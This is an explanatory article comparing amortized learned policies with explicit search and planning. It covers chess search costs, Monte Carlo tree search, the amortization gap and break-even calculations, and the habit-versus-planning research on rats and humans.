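# Amortized policies versus explicit search and the runtime cost of planning

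## Choosing by planning and choosing from a learned policy

An animal, a chess program or a language model can choose its next action in two broad ways. It can plan, or search, by predicting where each available action would lead and taking the one with the best predicted result. It can also apply a mapping from situations to actions that was fixed by earlier learning. Machine learning researchers call such a mapping an amortized policy when it takes a lot of computation to train and little to apply. Psychologists draw much the same contrast between deliberation and habit. Engineers face this choice when they decide whether a robot should solve an optimization problem at every instant or run a network trained on the solutions.

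A simple chess position shows the difference. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move. A player who calculates goes through White's 20 legal moves, imagines Black's replies to each, and judges the resulting positions. When the player considers rook to e8, which gives check, they find that Black has no legal reply, so the move is checkmate. A player who has seen hundreds of kings trapped behind their own pawns plays rook to e8 without calculating.

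If we add a black knight on c7, it guards e8, so the same rook move loses the rook. A player who calculates Black's replies sees the capture immediately. A player who relies on recognition avoids the mistake only if experience has taught them to distinguish guarded back ranks from unguarded ones.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A *state*, s, is the situation the system faces. In chess, this is roughly the placement of the pieces and whose turn it is. An *action*, a, is an option available in that state. A *reward*, r, is the numerical score for a single step. A chess program might receive 1 for giving checkmate and 0 for every other move. A *value function* estimates how good the eventual outcome will be, either from a state, V(s), or after a particular action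 in it, Q(s, a). Reward and value often differ. For example, a quiet move that makes checkmate unavoidable three moves later earns a reward of 0 but has a high value.

A *model* predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The rules of chess are a perfect model of how a move changes the board, but not of how the opponent will reply. A robot usually has to learn its model from data. *Explicit search* generates candidate actions or plans at decision time, predicts their results with a model, scores them and chooses by score.

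A *policy*, π, is any mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A program that searches also has a policy, since it chooses an action in every state. A policy is amortized when it returns its answer without solving the problem from scratch.

Most amortized policies today are neural networks, which are layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. One run of a network from input to output is a *forward pass*. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, a forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

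### The two ways as formulas

For a system that looks one step ahead, choosing by search comes to this:

chosen action = argmaxₐ E[ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state that the model predicts, E takes the average over whatever the model leaves uncertain, and argmaxₐ picks the action for which the bracket is largest. A system that looks h steps ahead compares whole sequences of actions instead:

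chosen sequence = argmax over a₁ … aₕ of [ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₕ, aₕ) + V(sₕ₊₁) ]

The value function at the end estimates the return beyond the horizon. In model predictive control, a common practice, the agent carries out only a₁ and then solves the whole problem again from the next state.

The amortized counterpart has no maximization in it:

chosen action = π(s; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the trained parameters. The maximizing took place earlier, and it ranged over parameters, not actions:

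trained θ = argmax over θ of E[ Q(s, π(s; θ)) ]

The last formula averages over the states that come up in training. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) interprets a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms this way, as methods for training a network to predict which action maximizes Q in a given state.

Training favours parameters that do well on average across states, so a policy can score highly overall and still fail in a rare state, such as the one with the knight on c7. The *amortization gap* is how much worse the network's answer is than the answer from solving the case directly.

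Training can also skip the objective. In imitation learning, engineers collect states and the actions that an expert or a slow solver chose in them, then fit θ to reproduce those actions. Amos warns that imitation does not assume any knowledge of the expert's objective. A network can therefore learn to act like a good optimizer even if nobody wrote down the objective or gave it to the network.

### Where the word comes from

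To amortize a cost is to spread it out. The term entered machine learning through statistical inference, which means working out probable causes from observations. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described algorithms for what they called amortized inference. The algorithms first do heavy computation to learn how to run a probabilistic model backwards, from observations to causes, and can then answer a wide range of questions quickly.

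Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human thought. They observed that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. People do not seem to work like that. In their example, most viewers at first see only black blotches in a well-known picture of a dalmatian, but once they have made out the dog, they see it instantly whenever they look again.

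They tested the idea with a puzzle about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. One question concerned an officer in the middle of the hierarchy, and a harder question included it as an intermediate step. Half of the 146 participants answered the easier question first. In that group, people's answers to the harder question correlated (0.28) with the answers probability theory gives when their own earlier answers are plugged in. The correlation was not significant in the group that answered the harder question first. A second experiment timed the responses and found that people answered the harder question faster when the easier one had come before it. The correlation is modest, and these people reused a stored intermediate result, which is more limited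 than a network's ability to generalize to new questions. In both cases, though, earlier computation reduces the work needed later.

Amortization with neural networks can save a lot of computing time. Amos timed a variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder infers a compact description of each image. For a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits, the trained encoder took about 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same inference problems from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. He puts the speed-up at 25,000-fold. This figure excludes training time, so amortization saves time overall only if the encoder is used on enough images.

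### Full and partial amortization

Amos distinguishes two kinds of model by whether they can access the objective at run time. A *fully amortized* model maps the situation to a solution without access to the objective, which can influence the model only during training. Amos finds that such models do best when solutions vary predictably from case to case and are not too large, and when the range of situations is fairly narrow. A *semi-amortized* model typically starts with a learned guess, then uses its access to the objective to improve that guess over several rounds.

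*Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026) calculates how many solutions a system must store to guarantee a required accuracy, given a fixed number of refinement steps at run time. It gives matching upper and lower bounds for convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley). A system can store fewer solutions if it does more refinement, or the reverse, at a rate that can be calculated. The bounds do not carry over directly to problems like chess, which are not convex.

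*Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a robotics system in which training moved most of the run-time optimizer's work into the network. The system generates a course of action with a network and can then refine it with an optimizer at run time. When the network had learned only by imitation, refinement raised its average success on simulated control tasks from 79.9 to 90.3 per cent. After further training meant to build the optimizer's effect into the network, the network alone reached 91.7 per cent and refinement added only 1.3 points. A stronger optimizer might have added more.

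Refinement can also make behaviour worse. Amos notes that when the value function is a learned estimate, a more powerful optimizer is better at finding actions whose value the estimate exaggerates.

### Two ends of a range

In AI safety, the contrast is best known from Millidge (2022), *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the company Conjecture. *Direct* optimization computes a response to each situation as it arises. Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures and spends most effort on the branches that look best so far. *Amortized* optimization learns a function from problems to solutions and relies on that function to generalize.

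Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would arrive at the best possible summary of its training data. If that data held no solution of the required quality, extra computation would not produce one. He argues that this matters for safety because a planner with enough computation can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour, whereas an amortized system should mostly stay near what it learned.

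This argument fits imitation better than it fits reinforcement learning. Millidge describes amortization as learning from a dataset of successful solutions, and in that case the data does limit how well the policy can perform. A policy trained on reward, by the formula above, needs no such dataset because it generates its own experience, and training can push it towards actions that no expert demonstrated. Both kinds of policy still depend on generalization, since in a situation unlike any in training they can rely only on their learned mapping.

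Few practical systems rely only on planning or only on a learned policy. Game programs such as AlphaGo run a tree search that uses a learned policy to suggest which moves to examine and a learned value function to judge positions without playing them out. Strong human players seem to do something similar, calculating a few lines of play that they have picked out by recognition. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid of this kind, mostly amortized because amortization saves so much computation, though he said he was highly uncertain.

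### Model-free and model-based

Reinforcement learning has an older pair of terms for nearly the same divide. *Model-free* methods learn values or a policy from past reward and consult them when acting. *Model-based* methods use a model that predicts consequences. "Model-based" roughly corresponds to "searches" and "model-free" to "amortized", and Millidge's mapping comes close to equating them, but treating them as equivalent can mislead in both directions.

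The term "model-based" is ambiguous because a system can use its model at different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes *decision-time planning*, where the agent uses the model to improve the action it is about to take, from *background planning*, where it uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. MuZero, which runs tree search over a learned model, plans at decision time. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the Dreamer agents train a policy network inside an imagined version of the environment "rather than planning at each step".

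*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded data and its own imagined play. The task takes sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 is generally called model-based, but its planning took place while its policy was being trained. When it acts, it uses that amortized policy to choose instead of searching.

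Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, found that the simplest versions of decision-time and background planning perform equally well. They also found that modern decision-time planners do as well as modern background planners or better, including when the agent has to transfer what it learned to a new task.

"Model-free" can also mislead, because the label describes how engineers built and trained a network, not what the network computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They concluded that a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban had learned to plan in this sense inside its activations.

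A formula like π(s; θ) doesn't specify how a network chooses an action. Training adjusts θ according to results, and a network might get good results by storing many rules or by running a search between input and output. Search takes computation, and a forward pass offers only a fixed amount. When computation per decision is scarce, do trained networks store rules instead of searching? A system that searches must contain some score for outcomes, so it has something like a goal, which it may pursue in ways that never appeared in training. A system that runs on stored rules may contain no such score, and it may appear to pursue a goal only in the situations that shaped its rules.

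## What search costs at run time and when stored answers are cheaper

At every decision, a planner has to predict what could follow from each of its options, and the number of possible futures multiplies with each step it looks ahead. If each situation offers b options (the *branching factor*) and the planner looks d steps ahead (the *depth*), there are b^d possible sequences.

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the average branching factor of chess at about 35. Looking ahead three moves for each side (six half-moves) therefore produces 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. A program that evaluates a million positions per second would need about half an hour to evaluate the final position of each line. Searching two half-moves deeper would multiply the work by 1,225 and take the same program about 26 days.

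### Pruning the tree

Chess programs can avoid searching most of these lines. The basic procedure, *minimax*, assumes that each side will choose its best move, and works backwards from the end of each line to score the moves at the start. *Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same score with less work. It records the result that each side can already guarantee, and abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it is worse than an alternative.

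In the earlier position with the black knight on c7, White is a knight down but can push a pawn to h3 without immediately losing anything more. A program that has established this might next examine rook to e7, which attacks the knight. One of Black's 26 legal replies, rook to a1, gives check and forces mate on White's back rank. If the program examines that reply first, it can skip the other 25, because nothing they lead to could make the rook move worth playing, but it saves nothing if it examines that reply last.

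The saving therefore depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Marsland gives a formula that Knuth and Moore proved for the ideal case, in which the program always tries the best move first:

fewest positions to judge = b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round d/2 up and down. For 35 moves and six half-moves, the result is 42,875 + 42,875 − 1, or about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to refute a move, so at every other level the search can follow one move instead of 35. Growth is still exponential, so even with perfect pruning, looking twelve half-moves ahead requires examining billions of positions.

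Perfect ordering would require the program to know the best moves before searching for them. Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, analysed trees whose final scores are random, so the order of moves carries no information. The effective branching factor then grows in proportion to b/ln b, compared with √b under perfect ordering. If the number of moves, b, rose from 35 to 350, the effective branching factor would roughly triple with perfect ordering and rise about sixfold in Baudet's random trees. Real programs come much closer to the ideal because even classical search relies on stored rules of thumb about which moves tend to be good. Marsland describes two of them: trying captures first, and trying moves that have just refuted a similar line.

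### Chance, hidden information and continuous actions

Chess is an easy case for a planner in that its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and each position has a short list of legal moves.

Dice add a branch for every possible roll. Two dice can fall in 21 distinguishable ways, so in a game with 20 moves per roll, each turn has 420 branches. Three turns ahead there are 74 million sequences, compared with 8,000 without dice. Pruning also helps less, because a move's value is an average over rolls, and one bad roll is rarely enough to rule the move out.

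Hidden information multiplies the situations the planner might be in. In Texas hold'em poker, when a player has seen only their own two cards, an opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card hands. The planner cannot solve 1,225 separate games and take the best move from each, because it has to act the same way in all the cases it cannot tell apart. It also has to account for what its bets reveal.

When actions are continuous, a planner cannot list every action to search. For a robot arm with seven joints, allowing only ten settings per joint gives ten million combinations for a single instant, and the best action may lie between the settings. Practical planners sample some candidate action sequences or improve one sequence by small adjustments, and usually neither method guarantees the best result.

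Prediction itself can also take a lot of computation. A chess program can apply the rules of chess with very little, but a planner with a learned model has to run a neural network for each imagined step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that whenever MuZero's search reaches a new point in the tree, MuZero runs one network to predict the next state and another to assess it.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

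Monte Carlo tree search examines some lines more deeply than others. It runs many *simulations*, each of which follows one path down the tree and adds one new position at the end. The best-known version comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. According to *AlphaDDA* (2021), AlphaZero's search stores four numbers for every move in the tree. N is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, W is the sum of the values they returned, Q is the average W/N, and P is the probability that a policy network gave the move before any search.

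At each position on the way down, the search picks a move with a formula called PUCT, which Rosin introduced in 2011 and DeepMind later refined:

chosen move = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is high for moves that the network favours and the search has seldom tried. The weight of the bonus is c. *Chess AI* (2021) gives AlphaZero's rule for c, under which c grows with the number of visits. With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), c starts at 2.5 and grows by only 0.02 over the first 400 visits.

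This example uses the position with the knight on c7 and invented numbers. Suppose the policy network has learned to favour back-rank checks but not to account for whether the destination square is guarded, so it gives rook to e8 a probability of 0.6. For simplicity, it splits the remaining 0.4 between only two other moves. Values run from −1 (White loses) to 1 (White wins), c is 2, and nine simulations have already run.

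| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to e8 | 0.6 | 5 | −0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Pawn to h3 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Rook to e7 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

In the *selection* step of the tenth simulation, the search follows pawn to h3 because it has the highest sum. It then applies the same formula to Black's replies, then to White's, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In the *expansion* step, it adds that position, and the policy network assigns a probability to each legal move there. In the *evaluation* step, a value network estimates how good the new position is, say −0.3 for White. If the game has ended there, the search uses the actual result instead. Finally, the *backup* step updates every move along the path with the −0.3, flipping the sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad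 for the other. Pawn to h3 now has four visits, a total of −1.5 and an average of −0.375.

The eleventh simulation goes through rook to e8 again. That move's bonus has risen to 0.63 because the position has had more visits, while the bonus for the pawn move has dropped to 0.38. But most simulations through rook to e8 reach the knight's capture, which lowers the move's average. After a few hundred simulations, most of the visits have gone to the pawn move, so AlphaZero, which picks the most visited move, plays it. The search needed hundreds of network runs to correct the policy's mistake.

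### Learned shortcuts inside the search

In this procedure the policy network makes the tree narrower. If the search seriously considers only three of the 35 moves in each position, six half-moves contain 729 lines instead of 1.8 billion. The formula never rules a move out, because the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, but it can grow too slowly to matter. With c at 2 and a probability of 0.001, the bonus reaches 0.1 only after 2,500 visits, so a search of 400 simulations may never try a winning move to which the network assigns that probability. Older chess programs ran a similar risk when they dropped unpromising moves from their lists. Marsland calls that practice "error prone and dangerous" but attractive because it shrinks the tree so much.

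The value network makes the tree shorter. Monte Carlo tree search originally estimated a position's value by playing each game to its end with random moves. *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS* (2021) explains that the neural version saves that time by using a network to predict the result. Chess programs had long done something similar with hand-written scoring rules, applied where the search reached its depth limit.

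Stopping a search early also causes errors. Marsland describes the *horizon effect*, in which a program plays delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss past its depth limit, so the search misses it. In his example, Black is bound to lose the queen, but even a search of eight half-moves might indicate that Black can save it by giving up four pawns. Black would lose the pawns and then the queen as well.

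Strong game programs such as AlphaGo combine both shortcuts. Their search is already partly amortized because they use training to determine where to look and when to stop. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, also used the search to improve its network. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which a better network strengthens the search, and the stronger search produces better games for the next round of training.

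The remaining search still takes a lot of time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) timed AlphaZero on 1,000 chess positions from standard openings. It took 4.5 milliseconds per position when they limited its search tree to a single position, which leaves the choice of move to the policy network. With 400 simulations, it took 293 milliseconds, about 65 times as long.

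### The break-even point

A policy is cheap to use, but somebody has to pay for its training. Let T be the one-off cost of producing the policy, c_s the cost of one decision by search, and c_p the cost of one decision by the network. After n decisions, search has cost n·c_s and the policy has cost T + n·c_p. The policy is cheaper once

n > T / (c_s − c_p)

All three costs must be in the same unit, such as money, energy or processor time. If c_p is at least as large as c_s, the policy never becomes cheaper overall than search.

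The chess dataset that Ruoss and colleagues built shows how large n can be. They used Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine, to score 15.3 billion combinations of a position and a legal move, at 50 milliseconds each. That adds up to 8,864 days of engine time, or 766 million seconds. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing a move with the same procedure takes about 1.5 seconds. The engine time spent on the dataset would therefore cover about 510 million decisions, which a player would make in almost 13 million games at 40 moves per game.

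That figure is close to the number of positions in the dataset, about 530 million, because labelling a position takes as much computation as choosing a move in it by search. So a policy that learns from n searched cases has to handle roughly n more before it saves as much computation as the labelling used.

The largest network took 57 milliseconds per position, which raises the break-even point to about 531 million decisions. Training it on 128 of Google's AI chips adds to T, which raises the break-even point further. But a network only has to be trained once for all its copies, so a popular program could reach half a billion decisions quickly.

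Both T and c_s depend on choices that engineers make. If Ruoss and colleagues had computed only one score per position, instead of one for every legal move, labelling would have taken about 307 days, and the break-even point would have been about 18 million decisions. But in their tests on a smaller dataset, using one score per position produced a weaker player. Giving Stockfish ten times as long for each score did not clearly improve the network, whose accuracy on chess puzzles went from 84.0 to 83.3 per cent.

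Search time is adjustable too. If the alternative were a quick search of 50 milliseconds per position, the 57-millisecond network would be slower, and no number of decisions would make up for the computation spent on training it. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are too slow to be practical chess engines.

### The amortization gap

The formula for n assumes that the policy and the search choose equally well. Usually they don't. For a single situation s, the amortization gap is

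gap(s) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, π(s; θ))

where a* is the best action in s and π(s; θ) is the action the policy returns. In practice nobody knows a* for certain, so researchers compare the policy with a strong search instead. If g is the average gap, expressed in the same unit as the other costs, the policy pays off after T / (c_s − c_p − g) decisions. In the chess example, suppose that the network's weaker moves cost its user as much, on average, as half a second of engine time. The break-even point then rises from 531 million to about 812 million decisions. If they cost more than about 1.44 seconds' worth, the policy never pays.

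The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, the image models whose encoders Amos timed. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, compared the encoder's answer for each image with the answer they got by optimizing for that image alone. They measured how well the model accounts for the image, in units called nats. The encoder lost 1.3 nats on handwritten digits, 4.2 on pictures of clothing and 37.5 on simplified colour photographs. They distinguished this loss from the *approximation gap*, which affects even the individually optimized answers because the model allows only answers of a simple form. On the photographs the approximation gap was 14.8 nats, so most of the total loss came from amortization.

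One cause of the gap is limited capacity. A network uses one set of parameters for every case, and a small one may be unable to represent the right answer for all of them. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units, the gap shrank from 1.3 to 1.1 nats on digits and from 4.2 to 3.1 on clothing. Depth is also part of capacity, since it limits how many steps a network can carry out in sequence. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates this limit from an *optimization gap*, which arises when training has not yet found the network's best parameters. More training can close that gap, but it can't make up for a network that is too small.

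The other cause is unfamiliar cases, where extra capacity can do harm because a large network may overfit its training data. On clothing images outside the training set, the larger encoder did worse than a smaller one whose answers could take a more flexible form. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity so that it generalizes better.

A network trained to imitate a chess engine can play much worse in unfamiliar variants. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to imitate Stockfish's choices in ordinary chess and entered it in tournaments against five weakened engines. It came third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. Although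 it lost much of its skill in Horde, about 96 per cent of its moves there were still legal.

On Lichess, against people and other programs, the same network earned nearly the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550), though the two ratings come from different groups of opponents. Mészáros and colleagues hypothesize that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, whereas people also rely on remembered openings and patterns, which are less useful in Chess960. A similar network, the smallest of the three main ones in the work of Ruoss and colleagues, did much worse in Chess960 than in ordinary chess, with its rating against other programs on Lichess dropping from 2054 to 1539.

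*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests narrowing the gap with a semi-amortized approach, which gives better answers than full amortization but saves less computation.

### When search is worth its cost

Search is the better choice for problems that come up rarely. A space agency that plans one trajectory to Jupiter would gain nothing from training a network on millions of solved trajectories. The case for search is also stronger when the stakes are high, because solution quality matters more, and in novel situations, where search is likely to have its largest quality advantage over a trained policy.

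Search suits problems that keep changing, because each change may require new training and so add another T. A policy then has to reach its break-even point before the next change. Search adapts faster, provided someone supplies the new rules and goal. Stockfish could play Chess960 without retraining, but Mészáros and colleagues had to use a different engine for Horde because Stockfish could not try to win against a side without a king.

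Stored answers are better when decisions are frequent and similar, as in sorting parcels or filtering spam. The computation used for training is then spread over a huge number of cases, few of which fall outside what the network has learned. A short deadline can also rule out search, regardless of the total computation. A robot that corrects its balance 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. A network as fast as AlphaZero's policy would meet that deadline, while a search of 400 simulations would take about 30 times too long. Monte Carlo tree search can stop early, but the fewer simulations it runs, the closer its result is to the network's output without search.

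Many tasks mix routine decisions with occasional hard ones, so it is attractive to use the policy by default and search only where the gap between the two is large. But measuring that gap in a particular case requires the search that the policy was meant to avoid. Designers have to rely on signs that take less computation to check, such as two moves with nearly equal scores or a position unlike any in the training data.

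## How animals and people divide work between habit and planning

Animals also have to decide whether planning is worth the time before they plan. To study how they decide, researchers need a way to tell whether an animal is planning. A rat pressing a lever for food looks much the same whether it presses because it expects the food or only because pressing has been rewarded before.

### Food that the rat no longer wants

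The standard test, *outcome devaluation*, comes from experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran in the early 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the food less appealing by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat until it is full. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count the presses. A moderately trained rat presses much less than before, while an overtrained rat keeps pressing at about the same rate.

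*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) gives the food a value of 1 during training and −1 after the illness. A rat that plans predicts that pressing the lever brings food, looks up the food's current value, and so values pressing at −1. A rat that relies on a stored value for pressing still values it at 1, because the stored value changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result, and it has not pressed since the illness. The lever must deliver nothing in the final stage, because receiving the food would start to lower the stored value and the two kinds of rat would soon behave alike.

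*Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of this research, confirms that the withheld food matters, because overtrained rats ignore devaluation only in tests without food delivery. Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on more than the amount of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of every trial, which gave the rats a conspicuous cue. They responded to devaluation after one session but had stopped doing so by the sixth. Long practice does not always produce a habit, however. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

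### Deciding which controller to use

Brain damage can remove one kind of control and leave the other. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), rats need the prelimbic region of the prefrontal cortex to act on the current value of an outcome. Damage to the neighbouring infralimbic region stops habits from taking over as training goes on. A brain with both controllers must select which one determines the next action, a process researchers call *arbitration*.

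In an influential 2005 paper, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the controller with the less uncertain estimate takes control. Early in training, that is the planner, because a few experiences are enough to learn that the lever brings food, while stored values need many repetitions to settle. But planning through a tree relies on approximations that leave some error however much the animal practises. The stored values keep improving and eventually become more reliable than the planner's estimates, so the rule predicts that overtraining produces habits.

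Keramati and colleagues argued that an animal should also consider the time that planning takes. In their model the habit system answers immediately and the planner slowly but correctly. The animal plans about an action a only if

VPI(a) > R̄ · τ

The right-hand side is the reward the animal gives up by stopping to think. It is the product of τ, the time it takes to work out the action's true value, and R̄, the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time. VPI, the *value of perfect information*, is how much the animal's choice would improve on average if it knew the true value. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains that the information has value only when it would change the choice, either because the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the apparent best.

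Suppose a rat's stored values are 1.0 for the left lever and 0.8 for the right, in units of food. The right lever's true value is uncertain: it could be 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Only 1.2 would change the rat's choice, and the rat would then gain 0.2, so the value of perfect information is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05. If planning takes two seconds and the rat has been getting 0.02 per second, planning forgoes 0.04, which is less than 0.05, so the rat should plan. If it has been getting 0.05 per second, planning forgoes 0.10, and it should press the left lever without planning. With more training, the possible values of the right lever might narrow to between 0.7 and 0.9. No value in that range would change the rat's choice, so planning would gain it nothing.

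The rat can apply this rule without planning first, because the VPI depends only on the stored values and their uncertainty. In simulations, Keramati and colleagues devalued the food after 40 or 240 training trials. The simulated animals stopped favouring the lever at once when this happened after 40 trials, but kept pressing it when it happened after 240, because they had stopped deliberating after about 100. Real rats show a similar change in mazes. At a junction, an inexperienced rat often pauses and looks back and forth between the paths, but it does this much less after extensive training.

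The two rules make different predictions for an animal choosing between two equally good options. Under the 2005 rule, enough training should make either response habitual, because only the reliability of the two controllers matters. Under the time-cost rule, planning should continue, because the stored values stay so close that a little remaining uncertainty could reverse the choice. Keramati and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats had two levers available at once, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. Even after extensive training, devaluing one food made the rats press its lever relatively less. This supports the time-cost rule, but the model assumes that the planner is always right. It also predicts that people's reaction times grow in proportion to the number of options, when they actually grow with its logarithm.

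### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one measurement per animal. For people, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced a task that separates habit from planning on trial after trial. A participant first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen otherwise. On the second screen, the participant makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

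Rare transitions make the task informative. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a blue screen and symbol B to a pink one. A participant picks A, lands on pink by chance, and wins money there. A participant who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick A again, while one who plans will want to return to pink and switch to B, which is more likely to lead there.

| Previous trial | Stored values (model-free) | Planning (model-based) |
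|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat the choice | Repeat the choice |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat the choice | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat the choice |

These are tendencies, since both kinds of chooser also take earlier trials into account. Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but less so if the win followed a rare transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that adds the two controllers' values, the median participant gave 61 per cent of the weight to stored values and 39 per cent to planning.

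Brain scans also showed a mixture of model-free learning and planning. Researchers had associated model-free learning with a signal in the ventral striatum that tracks the difference between expected and received reward. In this experiment, the signal also reflected expectations that only planning would produce, and did so more in people whose choices showed more planning. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a completely separate model-free learner.

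### Distraction, practice and stakes

If planning uses limited mental resources, a second task should reduce it. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people do a similar multistep task, with a demanding memory task added on some trials. Participants relied more on model-free choice on those trials and used both strategies on the others. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) found that disrupting this region on the right side of the brain also made model-free control dominant. Boureau and Daw (2015) say deliberation has an opportunity cost, because it occupies resources that other mental work could use. On this view, R̄ · τ is one case of a more general opportunity cost.

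Practice can reduce the effort of planning. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) trained people on the same task beforehand, and a second task then no longer impaired their model-based choices. These people kept choosing as planners do, whereas the simple account of overtraining would have predicted a drift into habit.

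People should also plan more when more is at stake, but the original two-step task is a poor place to look for this. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players who gave planning anything from no weight to full weight, and found that planning earned them almost nothing extra. They identified five reasons:

- The chances of payment stay between 25 and 75 per cent, so the options are often nearly as good as each other.
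- The chances drift so slowly that stored values can keep up.
- A planner who aims for one screen ends up on the other 30 per cent of the time.
- Each screen offers two options, so whichever screen a player reaches, one of them is probably decent.
- A single win or loss carries little information about an option's true chance of paying.

Fixing any one of these five problems made little difference, but fixing all of them strengthened the link between planning and reward about 230-fold. In the redesigned task, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and each planet gives a number of points that drifts over time. A planner who has just done well on the red planet knows which ship to take from either pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

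Kool and colleagues gave about 400 people one task or the other. The median weight on planning was 0.27 in the original and 0.48 in the new version. In the new version, people who planned more also earned more (a correlation of 0.55), and a fitted line gave 1.25 points per trial for full planners and 0.58 for pure habit users. In the original, the fitted difference was less than 0.5%, so people who relied on stored values earned almost as much as those who planned. People may have planned more in the new version because planning earned them more, but Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed routes or the possibility of losing points could also have prompted the extra planning.

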